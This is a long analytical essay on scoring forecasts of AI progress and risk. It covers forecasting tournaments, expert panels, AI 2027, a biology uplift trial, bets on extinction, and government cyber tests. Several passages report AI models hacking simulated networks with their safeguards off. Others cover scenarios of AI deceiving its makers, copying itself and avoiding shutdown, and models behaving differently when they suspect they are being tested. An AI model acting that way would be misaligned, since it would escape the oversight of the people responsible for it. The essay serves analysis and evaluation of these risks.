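In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' answers, as a partial remedy for slow feedback. In the tournament, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' better scores also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew, so a high score may reflect familiarity with a small community rather than foresight.

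If the two groups disagree because their forecasts can't be checked soon, they should agree more about the near future, and they did agree more on many short-range questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate.

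## Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall on the tournament's first 38 questions, but neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve. By mid-2025 AI systems had done far better than expected on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also done far better than expected at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave these results in 2022.

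| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the olympiad question is simply whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by July 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. If no AI had succeeded, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both almost perfect.

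The actual scores are very poor, but the result still favors the experts, because their forecasts made it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts a 79% chance of being the better guide. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. Those odds are too high, because improvements in the same language models contributed to most of the results, so the results are not independent.

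### Why overall accuracy was equal

Climate experts did worse than superforecasters at predicting progress in climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than generalists did, but only the AI specialists were closer to the truth. With only two fields, it is hard to tell how much of the AI experts' advantage came from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

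Two naive forecasts, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. They were hard to beat partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend forecast. Simple trend methods had also matched a complex British climate model over 10 to 20 years.

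The participants knew more than the public. A sample of educated laypeople scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, while the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began collecting monthly AI forecasts in June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as consisting of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give probabilities on questions with a fixed date and write down their reasons.

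The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant gap, and chance alone would produce about 20. So the panel gives little support to the common belief that economists doubt AI and industry staff oversell it.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeats some questions, so it can see whether the same people change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The averages below are for people who answered both times and come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

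| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved further. Four months of argument in the tournament had produced no such shift. Nine months of watching AI improve may have been more persuasive, although the questions were different and so were some of the people. The shift was modest. Most people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

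The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts do. The panel defines it as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. Both groups give an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. The first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Readers pointed out that the survey had instead asked what share of panelists would say in December 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. Someone who is 99% sure that a third of the panel will say so gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The institute corrected the report's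 wording, but the question still tests how well panelists predict one another, a weakness it shares with the tournament's reciprocal scoring.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

AI soon reached several of the levels the panel had forecast for the end of 2026 or later. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Since one problem is worth almost seven percentage points, the jump is less dramatic than it looks.

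The second case is harder to attribute to a small test. The testing organization METR estimates the longest software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

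In October 2026, Benjamin Todd collected many such cases in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sits on the panel, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

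| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
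| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Where Todd's figures overlap with the institute's, they mostly agree. Todd says that a model reached three hours on METR's measure in April, but METR published the result in May. The two sources differ more on LiveCodeBench Pro, where Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 and the institute gives 33%. On a 15-problem set, those scores would mean 8 and 5 problems solved. Both are far above the 14% that experts had forecast for 2026.

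Todd chose which forecasts to count, so we can't use the tally to estimate the average error of AI forecasts. Its conclusion is also convenient for Todd, who had argued for fast progress. But the tally includes Todd's own forecasts, and the two that missed were much too low.

Two habits caused Todd's errors and probably explain many of the other errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether the faster trend would last, often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points instead of doublings. Suppose a test score has risen from 2.5% to 5% in six months. Someone who adds 2.5 points every six months expects 12.5% after another 18 months, while someone who doubles the score each time expects 40%. The doubling can't continue indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%. Continuing the trend was a good naive forecast in the tournament,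 but forecasters still have to choose which trend to continue.

### Mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about research mathematics. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

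More recent forecasts did not help much either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of this happening within the year at only 5%. Some individuals did better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. He was right to within a few months, although a rival company found the solution first. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt made a similar prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

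The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had read the rules and therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027. Because of the waiting period, that forecast will almost certainly earn a Brier score of 0.0004, even though an AI solved one of the problems in 2026. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median of about 20%, largely because of Hassabis's remark. The 2030 question could still resolve as a yes, since the two years end in September 2028.

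### Company leaders

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that when the leaders of AI companies say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. This is hard to check because most of their statements give no probabilities and use undefined terms.

*Introducing LEAP* lists some forecasts that came with dates. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. It did not, since even the best model METR had tested by May 2026 could reliably do only tasks that take a programmer about three hours. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year left. In May 2025 he also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. There is no sign of that yet, but the period runs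 until 2030. Only Musk's prediction has come due. It was wrong, but one result is too few to test Todd's rule.

### *AI 2027*

Most warnings about AI are too vague to score, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI progress period by period, with many numbers and dates. In this scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon far exceeds human ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

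Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the pace it predicted. If the scenario has AI reaching some level 12 months after publication, and AI takes 16 months, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, which they later revised to 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

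Some predictions fell outside that range. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. But it also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen, and AI did not become as prominent a public issue as it expected.

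The forecasters' own expectations have swung widely. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than their old model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

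The forecasters graded their own work on measures they picked, and METR's estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. But they wrote their numbers down in advance, and they came much closer than the researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to prove a famous theorem. Only the early part of their story can be scored so far. Being right about programming in 2026 is fairly weak evidence about the later part, in which AI deceives its makers and may take over.

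### Speed and danger

The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, so the scores so far don't show whether superforecasters or experts are right about extinction.

However, this was a weak test because the groups' scores were very close together, only a few questions were about AI, and there were at most 169 participants. A modest correlation could easily have gone undetected. The result shows that nobody has yet earned special trust about extinction by being accurate on short-term questions, but such accuracy may still be relevant.

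Those who worry about AI can reply that many arguments for danger have fast progress as a premise. The first step in Joseph Carlsmith's argument was a 65% chance that powerful, planning AI becomes feasible by 2070. If recent progress raised that to 100% and left the next three steps unchanged, the chance that AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage would rise from about 14% to 21%. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 was also about four times as high when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, though still well below the experts'.

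The effect could be larger, because the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were counting on time to fix problems, and they would have less of it if AI improves in months. Paul Christiano reasoned this way in a November 2026 interview, described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He said that progress was on course to become very rapid, that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better.

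Most cautious forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or jobs by now, and they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the same. But this helps little in judging the danger from AI, since faster growth would not have changed the median risk estimate on either side of the adversarial collaboration.

Even if experts agreed on how fast AI will improve, they would still disagree about its economic effects. Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked experts to forecast those effects and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The same seems likely for extinction, since two people can agree that AI will surpass humans by 2030 and still disagree about whether it would turn against humanity.

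### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems are now about as good as superforecasters on the usual kinds of question. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores them on "dataset" questions, which it generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and on "market" questions, which come from sites where people bet on or forecast events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which usually call for judgment about one-off events.

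In the panel's results, published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2033. AI has not quite beaten the benchmark, but matched it two years before the earliest of these dates.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections before the July results. Its paper *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in 2024, so the AI systems face different questions and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It also argued that many of the questions reward quick access to data, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually do well by chance. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters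 for fall 2026.

On market questions, the AI also receives the market's current price, so a program that only copied that price would do fairly well. *The Copier Line* finds that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying the price would have.

A separate contest avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and programs answer the same questions at the same time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the programs trailed by 20 points a question in spring 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. The four best individuals were still human. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI programs held five of the top ten places, including first, in a different Metaculus competition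 that summer. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people.

These results mostly cover short-range questions, but the question of extinction is long-range. Alexander, drawing on conversations with the institute's staff, lists three other kinds of question that nobody has shown AI can forecast well.

- Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.
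- Causal questions ask what difference an action would make. If the economy does badly after one party wins an election, a bad economy may have caused the victory.
- Questions about AI itself have defeated both people and programs, as in the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem.

Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs a forecast of what that policy would cause, which combines all three kinds of question: conditional, causal and about AI. The causal part is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun events without the policy, which is also why veterinarians and modelers still disagree about the 2001 cull. The institute is trying to get around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then score a causal forecast against the results.

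## Experiments, capability tests and bets on AI risk

Researchers can test a narrow part of AI risk with a randomized trial, even though they can't replay events in the real world as they can in a game of *Freeciv*. They let a random half of the volunteers use AI and compare the two halves. Biology is an obvious subject, because many people fear that AI will help someone without training to make a dangerous virus.

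### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate how virologists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices had an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

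Of the 153 participants, a random 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

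Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial does not rule out that AI helped.

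Other measures point to a small benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less trust than one registered beforehand, but it is consistent with the step results.

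The novices had trouble getting useful answers from the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less confident that it did.

These results put a rough limit on how much mid-2025 models helped beginners who had four hours' training in using AI. They put no limit on how much late-2026 models could help, or on how much AI could help trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers. A real project would also be harder than the trial, because the organizers supplied the materials and split the work into separate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The lesson that written tests alone can mislead probably carries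 over, since models that beat experts on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

### Forecasts of the trial

The trial was also a rare chance to compare superforecasters and domain experts on a question with a clear answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

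| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. On the 2022 tournament's questions about AI progress, the domain experts had been closer than the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected less to happen in both cases, and this time little did. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner, but they were no worse at predicting what AI would add. Their medians imply that it would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The groups were so small that chance could explain the differences between them.

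Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and again estimated the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A large outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them and 9 raising them. The estimates also moved closer together, but this may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's numbers.

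They also said in advance that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if someone repeated the trial with newer models and 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the others. They thought this unlikely. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

### A biological threshold

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) had earlier sought the same kind of commitment in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that would change if AI acquired particular abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at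 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. The generalists gave similar answers, whereas the two sides in the tournament had differed about eightfold on the risk of extinction.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test. The groups had agreed about the danger and made the same mistake about the timing.

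Someone who held both median views could have given AI at most a one in five chance of passing the test by early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. After o3 passed, such a person should have raised the estimate to about 1.5%. There is little sign that people did. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%, although their definition of an outbreak was a little broader. The two panels were different, so this does not show that any individual broke a commitment. It does suggest that agreeing on a threshold in advance settles less than one might hope, because people can decide, once a model has passed, that the test was a poor measure of the danger. In this case they had a fair argument, since the novices with access to o3 did badly in the laboratory.

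The participants also agreed about remedies. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A government could act on this forecast without knowing whether AI had already passed that threshold.

### Breaking into simulated networks

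Hacking tests come closer to the real activity than written biology questions do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, builds simulated company networks and records whether an AI can take them over without human help. The table shows its results from April and December 2026.

| Network | Model | Runs completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
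| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The April result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed the network before. Staff estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, so staff could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

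They designed Zero Energy partly to find out. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to build, followed much of the standard advice on defense, and had no deliberately planted way in. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, wrote that the staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". They had underestimated progress before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 they thought the length of hacking task AI could do was doubling every 8 months. By February they had cut that to 4.7 months, and later models beat both projections. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

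The test was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models also ran with their hacking safeguards off, so the results do not describe the public versions.

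Under OpenAI's published threshold, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November, and the Institute said its own results supported the rating. The simulation is better evidence for the second condition than for the first, since it covers one network and no real systems. In response to the rating, OpenAI tested its safeguards harder but did not withhold the model.

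Tests have shown that AI can break into a hardened but unwatched network without help, but this changes the argument about catastrophe less than it might seem. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool can accept the result and worry about criminals instead. The most informative question in the 2024 adversarial collaboration was whether AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, and breaking into networks would help with only part of that. Like accident precursors at reactors, these tests give feedback before any disaster, but nobody has a model for estimating the probability of catastrophe from a network break-in. Success in a test is good evidence of an ability, but good behavior is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, because the output of recent models often includes suspicions that they are being tested.

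### What both sides agreed to expect

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people from both sides, appeared in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. Some of the writers had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The article makes 11 points, and the first five are about what will happen. Several depend on "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply.

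| What they agreed to expect | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI spreads gradually and people move on to other tasks | Holds so far |
| Until then, AI cannot work by itself for long periods | Doubtful |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology | Untested |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
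| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Strong AGI probably will not arrive before 2029 | Not yet due |
| In early 2029, AI still cannot discover new science independently | Probably wrong already |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | No date given |

Benjamin Todd's figures on employment, GDP and the FrontierMath problems support the first and fourth rows. On the second row, GPT-6 Astra typically worked for more than 40 hours on the simulated network without human help, but the authors could dispute that this counts as "long" because they did not define the term.

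The prediction about science looks more doubtful, because OpenAI has since released an AI-written solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. Arguably a mathematical proof isn't science in the sense they meant, but it is hard to believe they expected such a result ten months later. People who disagreed about almost everything else had agreed on this point and were apparently all wrong, as the biology experts and generalists were about the virology test. Opponents don't need to argue about a point they agree on, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

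The flight-booking item can hardly be proved wrong, because the authors said only that they would not be surprised. The item on strong AGI may no longer be common ground. When the authors wrote it, three members of the *AI 2027* team had median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Eli Lifland). Less than a year later, Lifland and colleagues thought that full automation of AI research was likely to be possible in 2027.

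That forecast could test the other side too. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow feedback from the real world limits how far AI can improve itself, but they write that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI overcomes that limit. Few people in this debate have so plainly named an event that would count against them. The two teams say they are working on measurements to show which of their predicted futures is coming.

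The other six points are mostly about policy. Both sides think nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that AI must not control critical systems. They want independent audits and more expertise in government, and they welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy. They also think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

### Betting on the end of the world

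A bet forces people to put a date and a price on a claim, but someone who predicts human extinction cannot collect on an ordinary bet, because everyone would be dead if they were right.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who also bet against global warming, got around this by paying first. Caplan (2017) calls Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful". Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. As Caplan puts it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "the optimist prepays the pessimist", who can then spend the money before the predicted end of the world.

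The bet works like a loan that the lender forgives if the world ends. Doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Caplan could otherwise have earned a real return *r*, the bet is fair, in money terms, when the chance *q* that AI ends the world is

*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

| Real return elsewhere | Chance of doom by 2030 at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
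| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who could earn more than 5.5% above inflation would profit by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they were certain that humanity would survive. The bet is therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, though it does show that he was willing to accept it in public.

A later bet is more informative because it doubles the money much faster. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development and that Colbourn supports. If still alive in January 2028, Colbourn must pay back €20,000 plus inflation, equivalent to a return of about 20% a year above inflation. Even if money elsewhere earned a real 2%, Colbourn would need to believe there was a 46% chance of extinction by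 the end of 2027 to break even, unless the publicity or the help to PauseAI was worth the difference.

Prepayment requires the optimist to trust the pessimist to repay years later. A pessimist who sets aside enough to repay cannot spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, which was the point of being paid first. Even with prepayment, only the optimist can get public credit for being right, because nobody would be around to credit the pessimist.

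Even that win would be modest evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% and another at 1%. If humanity survives, an observer who trusted them equally at the start should give the second a 66% chance of being the better guide. If the first person had said 10%, that chance would be only 52%. Survival until 2030 would not count against people who expect the danger to come later.

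Bets on AI progress are easier to settle. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would advance slowly. According to the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them explained their likely loss by saying "my AI timelines were simply too long", and had not noticed that past trends already pointed to defeat. The losing side changed its mind before the bet ended, unlike Armstrong and most of his critics in the climate bet. The same page gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning another bet with Barnett, on whether AI could pass Caplan's exams in 2029. Caplan could well lose that bet and still win his bet with Yudkowsky.

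Caplan also has a long-term bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if one of several dramatic changes, such as a fourfold rise in world output, plausibly happens by the end of 2044. Caplan judges what is plausible, so the bet depends on Karnofsky trusting his opponent.

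### Who runs the tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, which may prefer a finding that AI gives novices little help, helped fund the laboratory trial. The Forum and the other funder, Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main measure in advance and grading samples blind also made the result hard to bias, and Hong and colleagues discuss at length the signs that AI did help.

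The AI Security Institute is publicly funded and published a technical report on Zero Energy, but it depends on companies for early versions of their models with the safeguards off. All three models in its Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, though staff expect to test other companies' models later. OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical" and applied it to its own model before the Institute's results came out. The Institute's support is still some evidence for OpenAI's rating, because a company gains little from rating its own product dangerous and a government laboratory had no obvious reason to agree.

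Outside audits could widen this kind of check. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce controls, including some meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date.

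Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. But auditors inside a company could see what a test on a simulated network cannot show, such as what models did during ordinary work and how often staff overrode a warning. If they counted such events the same way at all six companies and published the totals, both sides of the argument would have a record to make predictions about. The joint article asked for something similar, with independent auditors examining models during training as well as at the end.
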